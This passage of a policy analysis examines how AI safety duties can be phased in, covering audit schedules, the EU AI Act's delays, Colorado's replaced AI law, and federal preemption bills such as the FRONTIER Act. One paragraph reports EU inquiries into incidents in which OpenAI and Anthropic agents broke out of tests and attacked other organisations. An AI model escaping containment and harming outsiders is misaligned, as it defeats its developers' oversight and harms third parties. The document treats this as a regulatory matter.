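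The free permits secured consent, but the emissions reports made the later cuts possible. A lenient first stage for AI should likewise produce measurements that someone can use to argue for the next stage.

### What a recurring order can prove

In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) checked whether other countries followed the same order. They sorted the climate policies of the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters into eight types, such as subsidies, regulation and public information. Fifteen of these countries had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020, and in 12 of them carbon pricing tended to come last. If the order were random, it would come last in about two of the 15.

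They also counted how many combinations of policy type and economic sector each country had used, out of a possible 48. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations than countries that did not. Those with more policies also tended to start with a higher price, but that result was less robust.

This doesn't prove that early policies made carbon prices possible. Governments may simply leave the least popular policy until last, or they may already plan a carbon price and adopt subsidies to prepare for it. The link between earlier policies and carbon pricing weakened when Linsenmeier and his colleagues controlled for national characteristics such as wealth, and they don't claim it is necessarily causal.

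The sample is also less varied than it looks. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Britain all adopted carbon pricing through the same EU decision in 2003, so they are closer to one case than five. Gaps in the data excluded early adopters such as Sweden and Norway. Because the list covers only steps that led to a carbon price, it also leaves out countries that got stuck at subsidies.

Pahle and colleagues set a stricter test for claiming that one policy led to another. A researcher should identify the barrier to the stricter policy, show how the earlier policy weakened it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. Illinois's audit law came after California's SB 53, but nobody has shown that SB 53 changed the leading labs' minds about audits.

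### Would the same sequence work for AI?

The clearest barrier to audits is a shortage of qualified auditors, which California's SB 813 has begun to address. Biber's advice about subsidies also suggests funding a few testing centres well instead of giving small grants to fifty.

The new auditors could become a supportive interest group, as California's clean-energy investors did. A firm that has hired and trained evaluators would lose money if a legislature repealed the audit duty, so it would have a reason to testify against repeal. As a business, it might also persuade legislators who distrust advocacy groups.

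But there are very few frontier labs to audit. If six labs each paid $5 million a year, auditors would earn $30 million in total, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. Auditors also profit from selling more audits, which won't always make models safer. They might lobby for a long checklist and oppose free government tests that would find more problems. Hospitals, banks and insurers that rely on frontier models would be stronger allies if the audits gave them information they could use.

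American accounting shows the limits of relying on auditors for support. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have outside auditors examine their financial controls, which brought the large accounting firms a lot of work. Regulators kept postponing that requirement for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently.

The cost of safety testing may not fall as the cost of solar power did. Factories made solar panels cheaper by producing millions of nearly identical ones, but evaluators have to test new models every few months, and last year's tests may be too easy. Evaluators can automate some of the work and reuse their tools, so any given test will probably get cheaper, but finding out whether the newest model is safe could still get more expensive.

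Early rules can also protect the biggest companies from competition. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a lab that earns $500 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Meckling and colleagues warn that an early policy can let companies capture excess profits and lock in a poor approach. In AI, the leading labs could help design audit methods around their own tools, and a newcomer with a different kind of model would have to pay to adapt to those methods. A sponsor can limit this by funding public testing tools and setting a date for reviewing the methods.

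### Five ways to phase in a duty

| Tool | What it is good for | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed start | Gives companies and regulators time to prepare | Opponents spend the time renegotiating | Halfway through the wait, the standards are unwritten and people are still arguing about the date |
| Size threshold | Spares small companies and leaves fewer opponents | A small developer releases a dangerous model | Exempt developers' models match covered ones on dangerous tasks |
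| Trigger | Ties a duty to evidence of danger or readiness | The company controls the measurement, or nobody takes it | A measurement is due and no result appears |
| Sunset clause | Reassures people who fear a permanent mistake | A useful rule lapses because legislators are deadlocked | A year before expiry, nobody has begun a review |
| Escalating sanctions | Rewards cooperation and saves severe penalties for serious cases | The regulator never goes beyond warnings | One company gets repeated warnings for the same fault |

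Companies sometimes change their size to stay below a threshold. French employers take on many extra duties once they have 50 workers, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that an unusual number of firms have just under 50. A lab is unlikely to turn away revenue to avoid an audit, but it could move a model into a small subsidiary. SB 53 prevents this by counting the revenue of affiliated companies together. That rule does not solve the problem of a start-up that trains a very capable model before it has many customers.

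People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree to a trigger, under which a duty starts only when a dangerous model appears. A lab that expects no such model for ten years gives up little by accepting. But if the lab runs the only test, it can choose an easy one or argue about the wording, as OpenAI did over its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A law can deal with this by having someone else run the test and by starting the duty if there is no result by a set date.

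With a sunset clause, supporters of a rule must win a vote to keep it, whereas otherwise opponents would have to win one to weaken it. In the agenda-setter model, suppose the current rule has a strictness of 3 and a governor's ideal is 4. She will sign a new rule no stricter than 5. If the current rule is about to expire and leave no rule at all, a strictness of 0, she will sign anything up to 8. But a sunset also gives more power to a committee chair whose ideal is only 1. He can refuse to renew anything stricter than 2, when without the sunset he would need others to agree before he could weaken the rule. A sponsor should therefore accept a sunset only if everyone who could block renewal wants a fairly strict rule.

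Even a popular law can lapse by accident. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, despite support in both parties, because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

A safer option is to make a concession expire. Colorado's new AI law gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before the attorney general can sue. That right ends on January 1, 2030, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Enforcement will then get stricter unless legislators change the law.

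### Europe postponed the duties that had not started

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and set different start dates for different duties. In July 2026, an amending law called the Omnibus changed some of them.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
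| Enforcement of those model duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards before the high-risk rules began, and companies would comply by following them. The standards were late, and some member states had not appointed the authorities to enforce the rules, so companies could fairly complain that they didn't yet know how to comply.

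In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the readiness condition and made the deadlines the fixed start dates. That gave companies certainty, but they now get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

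The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies that had spent money to be ready gained nothing over those that had waited, and will probably be slower to prepare for the new dates.

Reopening the law also allowed supporters of stricter rules to win the new ban. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Unlike the high-risk rules, this ban addressed a harm people had already seen and didn't need years of technical standards.

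The duties on general-purpose models weren't delayed. They had applied for almost a year by then, developers had a finished Code of Practice to follow, and they covered far fewer companies than the high-risk rules did. Any of these could explain why the dates didn't change, so the case doesn't prove that starting early protects a duty. But companies have less to gain from delaying a duty they already follow.

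The act still gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. As Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out, the duties that apply depend on when a model was released as well as who made it. Frontier labs replace their models so often that the extra time will matter mostly for old ones.

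### Colorado's law never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, not with frontier safety. Companies using such software would have had to assess its impact and run programmes to manage the risk, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite his doubts. Most of its duties were due to begin in February 2026, and in his signing statement, quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, he cited the "long timeline for implementation" as one of the features that made the act acceptable. He also asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed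 by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Within a month, state leaders had promised to revise it. MultiState had already suggested that the effective date might be the law's most important provision.

In August 2025, Governor Jared Polis called a special session, where a bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have replaced the state's AI Act with a simpler transparency law. Government Technology reported that more than 50 civil society groups supported that approach and warned that further delay would leave people unprotected. By then, the act's likely defenders were willing to accept a weaker law if it took effect sooner. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that legislators could not agree on amendments, so they only moved the start date to June 30, 2026.

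In April 2026, xAI sued to block the act. The federal government moved to join the case, its first such move in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement and that a federal court temporarily blocked it on April 27.

Legislators introduced a replacement four days after the court order and passed it 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on May 14. Legislators could move so quickly because a task force convened by the governor had already spent six months on a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats. The lawsuit probably affected the replacement's timing more than its content.

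The new law drops the impact assessments and risk programmes. From January 2027, companies must tell people when software plays a significant part in such a decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and let them ask for a human review. The law is broader in one way, as National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes, because it removes the old exemption for small businesses. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the old one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

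Without the long delay, Polis might have vetoed the original act, so the delay wasn't necessarily a mistake. The bigger problem was that every important duty was set to start on the same date. Like the ergonomics rule, the act had helped nobody by the time its opponents attacked it. Rodriguez could have made the duty to notify people take effect within a few months and left the impact assessments for later. Notices are cheap, and people who had received one might have objected to losing that right. Illinois has taken a similar risk by delaying its frontier audits until 2028.

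### Europe's first steps toward penalties

Once a duty is in force, the regulator can tighten it by becoming less patient with companies that ignore it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts with advice and persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, and finally to taking away its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off.

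Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end with persuasion, at the wide base. If regulators punished every mistake, honest companies would learn to hide problems, but cheats would benefit if regulators forgave everything. Persuasion works better when companies know that a severe penalty is possible. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company down will rarely dare to use it, so it also needs penalties between persuasion and closure.

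The EU's powers over general-purpose models follow roughly this pattern. The AI Office can talk informally with a developer, send a formal request for information, test a model itself, order changes and restrict the model's availability. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $50 billion in sales, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

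Before its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, the AI Office relied mostly on discussion. Mätzler, a lawyer who saw its approach firsthand because his firm represents developers, describes it as very cooperative during that period in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office sent its first formal requests in late August, on August 24 according to Mätzler and August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

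According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the office's informal talks. Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend this move from informal talks to formal requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives a similar total for both sets combined, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

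In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the companies' replies. One legal question is how the act's research exemption applies when a model under test attacks an outsider. The sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

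Investigations take time, so four months without a fine is not a sign of failure. The Commission has also been building the capacity to go further. It is setting up secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and it can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

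However, the detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that officials would normally have five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would stop a company from avoiding a fine by stalling. But a fine imposed five years after an incident would do little to change how a lab tests its next model. Early orders to fix a problem would probably achieve more, if the Commission is willing to issue them to American companies. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws against US firms.

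If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate and the Commission responds with another round of questions, developers will have good reason to doubt its threats.

### An illustrative schedule for an audit duty

The schedule below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It assumes a law passed in spring 2027 that covers six labs. A drafter would need to check the dates and targets with evaluators. An independent public auditor would run each capacity test three months before its stage begins.

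| Stage and start | Duty | Capacity test | Default if the test is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. October 2027 | Each lab completes a standard safety report, gives the agency its evidence and publishes a summary | The agency has issued the report form and can store secrets safely | Labs use a form printed in the law, and officials read the evidence at the lab |
| 2. July 2028 | An approved outside auditor checks whether the lab has followed its safety framework | Approved auditors can complete six audits a year | Auditors start with the labs that have the highest revenue, and agency staff inspect the rest |
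| 3. July 2029 | Auditors also test the lab's newest model and its safeguards | In trials, two separate teams agree on at least 80% of their findings | Two teams test each model, and the agency can fine a lab only for faults that both find |
| 4. July 2030 | A lab must fix serious faults before it releases a model | Auditors have completed 90% of stage-three tests within 45 days | The agency can hold back a release for up to 30 days while auditors finish |

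Suppose the public auditor finds in April 2028 that approved firms can complete only four audits a year. An ordinary postponement would excuse all six labs. Under the default, the four labs with the highest revenue get a full audit on time, and agency staff carry out a simpler inspection of the other two.

A lab must not gain from a missed test, or it might try to cause one, for example by hiring evaluators away from audit firms. If a full audit costs $5 million and an inspection costs $2 million, a lab saves $3 million when a shortage of auditors means it is inspected instead of audited. The law could remove that gain by charging every lab $5 million in either case. If two labs were inspected, the $6 million left over would pay to train more auditors.

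The first stage starts within months so that hospitals and banks can benefit early. They could use the published summaries when they choose a model, and they would notice if a legislature took the summaries away. In stage two, labs could have 60 days to fix a first fault, but that right would end in July 2029 with no further vote needed.

A missed capacity test would trigger the default automatically, so the agency could not postpone a stage. If the public auditor did not publish a result on time, the stage would begin as planned. Legislators could still vote for a delay, as they did in Europe and Colorado, but they would have to do so openly.

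Three years may be too slow if models improve quickly, so the law could include a trigger that brings the next stage forward to 60 days after a serious incident. If there weren't enough auditors by then, the default for that stage would apply instead.

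## Fit state and federal rules together

Federal law can preempt a state's AI safety rules even if the state phases them in carefully. This can happen because the rules conflict with a federal law or because Congress bars states from legislating on the subject.

Preemption is the main bargaining chip in American AI law because developers want one national rule and only Congress can reliably override state laws. Developers have little reason to support a bill that imposes duties without preemption. State legislators want to keep the laws they have passed and the power to pass more. Safety advocates want federal duties, and some would give up state laws to get them. Nearly everyone except developers opposes preemption without duties.

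### A floor, a ceiling and a freeze

Suppose Congress required labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while one state allowed 15 days and another 24 hours.

| Type of preemption | State that allows 15 days | State that allows 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Labs must report within 72 hours | Labs must still report within 24 hours |
| Ceiling | Labs must report within 72 hours | Labs have 72 hours, and the state can't demand more |
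| Three-year freeze | The state can't enforce its deadline until the freeze ends | The same |

The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states can set a higher one. A federal floor for AI safety rules gives labs much less uniformity than a ceiling because they still have to satisfy the strictest state.

A temporary freeze on state rules is less mild than it looks, because Congress can renew it. In 1998 Congress barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Unless Congress passes federal duties along with a freeze, nothing may replace the state rules.

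### What one rule is worth to developers

The industry argues that state laws are multiplying too fast for companies to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, a trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption.

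These figures have little to do with frontier safety. By the end of 2025 only California and New York had frontier safety laws, so nearly all of the 131 dealt with something else. At a debate on December 1, 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, took his example of conflicting rules from online safety. Keith reports him saying that some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not solve that problem, because it leaves state laws protecting minors in place.

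Whether labs and safety advocates could agree on a federal ceiling depends partly on how strict each side expects state rules to become. For a rough calculation, suppose both sides expect state rules to reach 5 on the agenda-setter model's invented scale of strictness, and that coping with differences between states is as burdensome for labs as one more point of strictness. Labs would accept a ceiling of up to 6, and advocates would accept anything above 5, so they could make a deal in between. If labs instead expected the states to stop at 3 while advocates still expected 5, labs would accept no more than 4, and there would be no deal.

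Labs are therefore less willing to make concessions for preemption if they have any hope of getting it without them. States also weaken their own bargaining position a little when they copy each other's laws, because labs gain less from replacing similar laws with a single federal rule.

### From a moratorium to a floor

| Attempt | Federal duties offered | State powers taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
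| Moratorium, May to July 2025 | None | Enforcement of most AI laws, for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | None agreed | Broad power over AI | Left out of the bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | None directly; lawsuits and loss of some funding | In force |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside verification | Rules on model development, for three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
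| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, power to halt | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | The same, with wider incident reporting and new duties on AI that helps build AI | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Summary published |

The House passed the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a tax and spending bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for areas such as child safety, but Blackburn withdrew her support and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.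 That margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost.

That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump supported them. But they never settled on a federal standard to replace the state laws, state officials from both parties objected again, and Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

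Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and a threat to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws are "onerous". In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

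The administration has also used political pressure. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's transparency bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Such pressure works best on legislators from the president's own party. Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature, passed a stricter bill three months later.

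The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was the first of these attempts to offer a substantial trade. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protection and independent verification among the draft's main frontier duties. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

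In return, states would have lost more than their frontier safety laws. Saxena reports that the freeze would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. People who cared about copyright or deepfakes would have lost these rules in exchange for duties that mostly concerned catastrophic risk.

The bipartisan draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a joint letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress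 Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later. Its preemption was narrower but permanent, and it dropped the whistleblower protections. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan said the advocacy group Public Knowledge now supported the bill, after she worked with the group on its objections to the June draft.

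Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the bill an improvement but said it still needed critical changes, objecting to its preemption of state safeguards and its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the second problem more precisely. Members of the public, including lab employees, could report incidents to the government in confidence, but nothing in the bill would stop a lab from firing an employee who did. The June draft had included whistleblower protections that applied across the industry and that employees couldn't sign away. Restoring them would be a small concession for the sponsors and would address one of ARI's two objections.

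Trahan tried to meet the other condition on November 19, when she published a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she promised that the full text would follow. The revision would also require disclosure and audits when a lab uses AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to a report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

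### Compare the preemption clause with the duties

A sponsor should check that a bill removes state rules only where it replaces them with federal ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act removes some state rules without replacing them.

The act's duties apply to frontier developers, and the heaviest ones only to companies with large revenues and development budgets. But the preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a small company used less than 10^26 operations to train a model that was very good at designing viruses, it would have no duties under the act, and no state could make it publish a safety plan or report an incident involving catastrophic risk.

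This mismatch could grow, because officials could raise the act's thresholds but not lower them. Each increase would free some developers from federal duties without restoring states' power to regulate them. Congress could fix this by preempting state duties only for developers that have a matching federal duty.

The clause also doesn't define "new" state obligations. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it has applied since January 2026. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, but the summary isn't part of the law. If Congress wants to displace those three laws, it should name them in the text.

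States would keep some important powers. The clause covers transparency, audits and incident reports, so a state could probably still protect whistleblowers. It might even be able to revive SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, although labs would surely argue in court that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme. A proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn would leave states with less power. According to her office's summary, it would preempt state regulation of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

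The FRONTIER Act would also give states something in return. State attorneys general could choose to receive audit and incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The federal definition of a critical safety incident also includes the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, but California's does not. If these duties were already in force, California might reasonably trade parts of SB 53 for them.

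### State law could stop before federal law starts

The order of enactment matters because Congress can preempt a state law in a day, while an agency may need years to build a replacement. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, raised this problem about a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the main duties from the three state laws, strengthen CAISI and then preempt state rules on the same risks.

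Khan objected that several parts of OpenAI's plan depend on things that don't exist yet. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure how close a lab is to losing control of a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. There is also no established group of certified assessors. If Congress preempted state laws before these existed, developers could spend years without a working state or federal regime.

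The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of the same problem. Its preemption clause has no start date, so it would normally take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Suppose that happened on July 1, 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | California, New York and Illinois lose the power to enforce the preempted duties |
| December 28, 2027 | Federal rules on safety plans and on licensing verifiers are due |
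| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's audits would have begun |
| July 1, 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish a federal safety plan and hire a compliance auditor |

For up to a year, a large lab could break its own safety plan and no American government could fine it under these laws. Labs probably wouldn't take their plans down, since the EU still requires safety work from them. But they could weaken a plan, or ignore an inconvenient part of it, with much less legal risk.

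A year is also the optimistic case, because it assumes officials meet their deadlines. Khan points to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, the government still had not settled what counts as an incident that companies must report.

Delay would be worse under OpenAI's plan, which would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but let a developer go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the fewest staff. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She also questions whether Congress needs to create a new industry of private assessors for roughly five labs. Government assessors might be ready sooner and would not depend on the labs for business. However, officials have already stopped CAISI from publishing its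 results, which is a reason for caution about relying on government staff.

### Make preemption depend on working federal rules

The simplest remedy is to leave state laws in force until the federal duties operate. Congress should do this one duty at a time, because labs can publish safety plans much sooner than anyone can license enough verifiers. For each duty, the bill should define "operate" by an event outsiders can see. For example, a state could keep enforcing its audit law against a lab until that lab files its first federal audit.

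Starting preemption only when the federal duty takes effect would also give labs a reason to help the agency finish its rules. If preemption started immediately, labs would gain from every month that officials spent arguing. The drawback is that labs may have to prepare for two sets of rules for a time, but they already comply with California's.

Congress has linked preemption to federal action before, in its 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal restriction on a chemical displaces state restrictions only once it takes effect. While the EPA is evaluating a high-priority chemical, states can't add new restrictions on it, but they regain that power if the agency misses its deadline, as it often has.

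A bill also has to specify what happens to preemption if the federal duties end. If the duties expire after three years and preemption doesn't, developers will remain exempt from state rules without having to meet the federal ones. Both should end on the same date. Preemption should also end if a later Congress repeals a duty or a court blocks it. The critique in *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a court challenge a particular concern, because the federal law might be struck down after it had displaced the state ones.

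The audit clause could read: "A state may enforce its audit law against a developer until that developer files its first federal audit. The state may enforce it again 30 days after the federal audit duty expires, is repealed or is blocked by a court." A lawyer would need to define the terms, but negotiators could agree on the principle first.

A federal floor avoids much of the timing problem because stricter state laws stay in force. But someone has to decide whether a state law is stricter, and that can be hard. One audit law might give auditors more access to a model, while another makes the developer publish more of the findings. Congress could tell courts to compare the laws one duty at a time and to leave the state law in force until they rule. A hostile federal official should not be able to suspend a state law just by declaring it weaker than the federal one.

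EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would rely less on a special clause. According to Keith, Butler argued in the December debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let ordinary preemption settle any direct conflicts. That would suit safety advocates, but it would give developers very little certainty about what states might add later.

### Should safety advocates have made a deal earlier?

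Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before the midterms, makes the best argument for trading early. He wanted safety advocates to accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models. The preemption would cover frontier safety and some other subjects where differing state rules seemed especially burdensome.

Leicht expected both safety advocates and people who want faster AI development to lose influence as the public paid more attention to AI. He predicted that voters would care about jobs and children, and that politicians would write laws about those subjects instead. Advocates might get a frontier safety clause into a child safety bill, but their allies would have little reason to defend it if part of the bill had to be cut. Leading the Future could make this worse by threatening members of Congress who worked with safety groups.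 Leicht thought a bargain between the two camps would secure a minimum of federal safety law and spare both an expensive fight.

Leicht didn't think advocates should accept just any offer. He thought Dean Ball's proposal, preemption in exchange for putting SB 53 into federal law, offered too little, because California's law already existed and didn't seem to be in much danger. He wanted at least light testing of models before release, or some basic regulation of the companies that build them.

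Labor and child safety groups would have had good reason to object to Leicht's deal. They had helped defeat the moratorium, and they could have lost state laws they valued in return for federal rules that mattered mainly to safety advocates. Leicht recognised that the deal would hurt advocates' relations with their allies, so he recommended starting the talks in private. Private talks might have produced a text sooner, but groups that learned of the bargain late would have felt betrayed, and few would have defended the law when someone tried to repeal it.

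Events since then suggest that waiting increased the concessions needed to win preemption. Ball had offered roughly the requirements of SB 53 in exchange for it. By July 2026, Illinois had required audits, and a leading House Republican had sponsored a bill with federal audits and a power to halt dangerous models. In November, Trahan was offering no preemption of stricter state laws.

State laws were only part of the reason. Bullock describes a marked shift in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, including among Trump officials who had dismissed such risks for months. Advocates who waited could not have counted on that shift, and they still have no federal statute. A deal on Leicht's terms in early 2026 might have started federal testing by now, while the stronger offers are still proposals.

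He was also right that the public would worry mainly about other things, as the votes on data centers showed. But safety advocates kept more influence in Congress than he feared. In November, House members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members.

### What the 2026 election changed

From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can stop any bill that preempts state laws and imposes no duties in return. Passing their own version is harder, because even if every Democratic senator supported Trahan's floor, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

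Trahan may therefore have made her bill easier to pass in the House but harder to enact. Obernolte's support matters more for getting it enacted than for getting it through the House, because he could help persuade Senate Republicans and the White House. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins must start again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

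In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Maloy could be a useful sponsor because another Utah Republican has already championed a frontier safety bill against the White House's wishes. But two rival bills could divide the few Republicans willing to support either one.

Democrats haven't agreed on who should write AI law. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, said in October that he might create a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't stated a position.

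This dispute affects the substance of a deal because preemption and safety duties could end up in different committees, and one might then pass without the other. A select committee could keep them together, but the House would have to give it the power to send bills to the floor, which such committees often lack. Without that power, it could hold hearings, but Energy and Commerce, where Trahan sits and the FRONTIER Act was sent, would still control the text. Under any arrangement, sponsors can protect the bargain by stating in the preemption clause that preemption has no effect until the duties are law.

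The election probably strengthened the states more than it strengthened Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. Fiefia plans to bring back his bill in Utah. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports. He said at the December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His bill is consistent with that position only if states act on catastrophic risk until Congress does.

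If more states pass such laws, labs may accept a stricter federal rule to replace them. Labs could also wait for a friendlier Congress, especially if they think Trump will veto anything they dislike.

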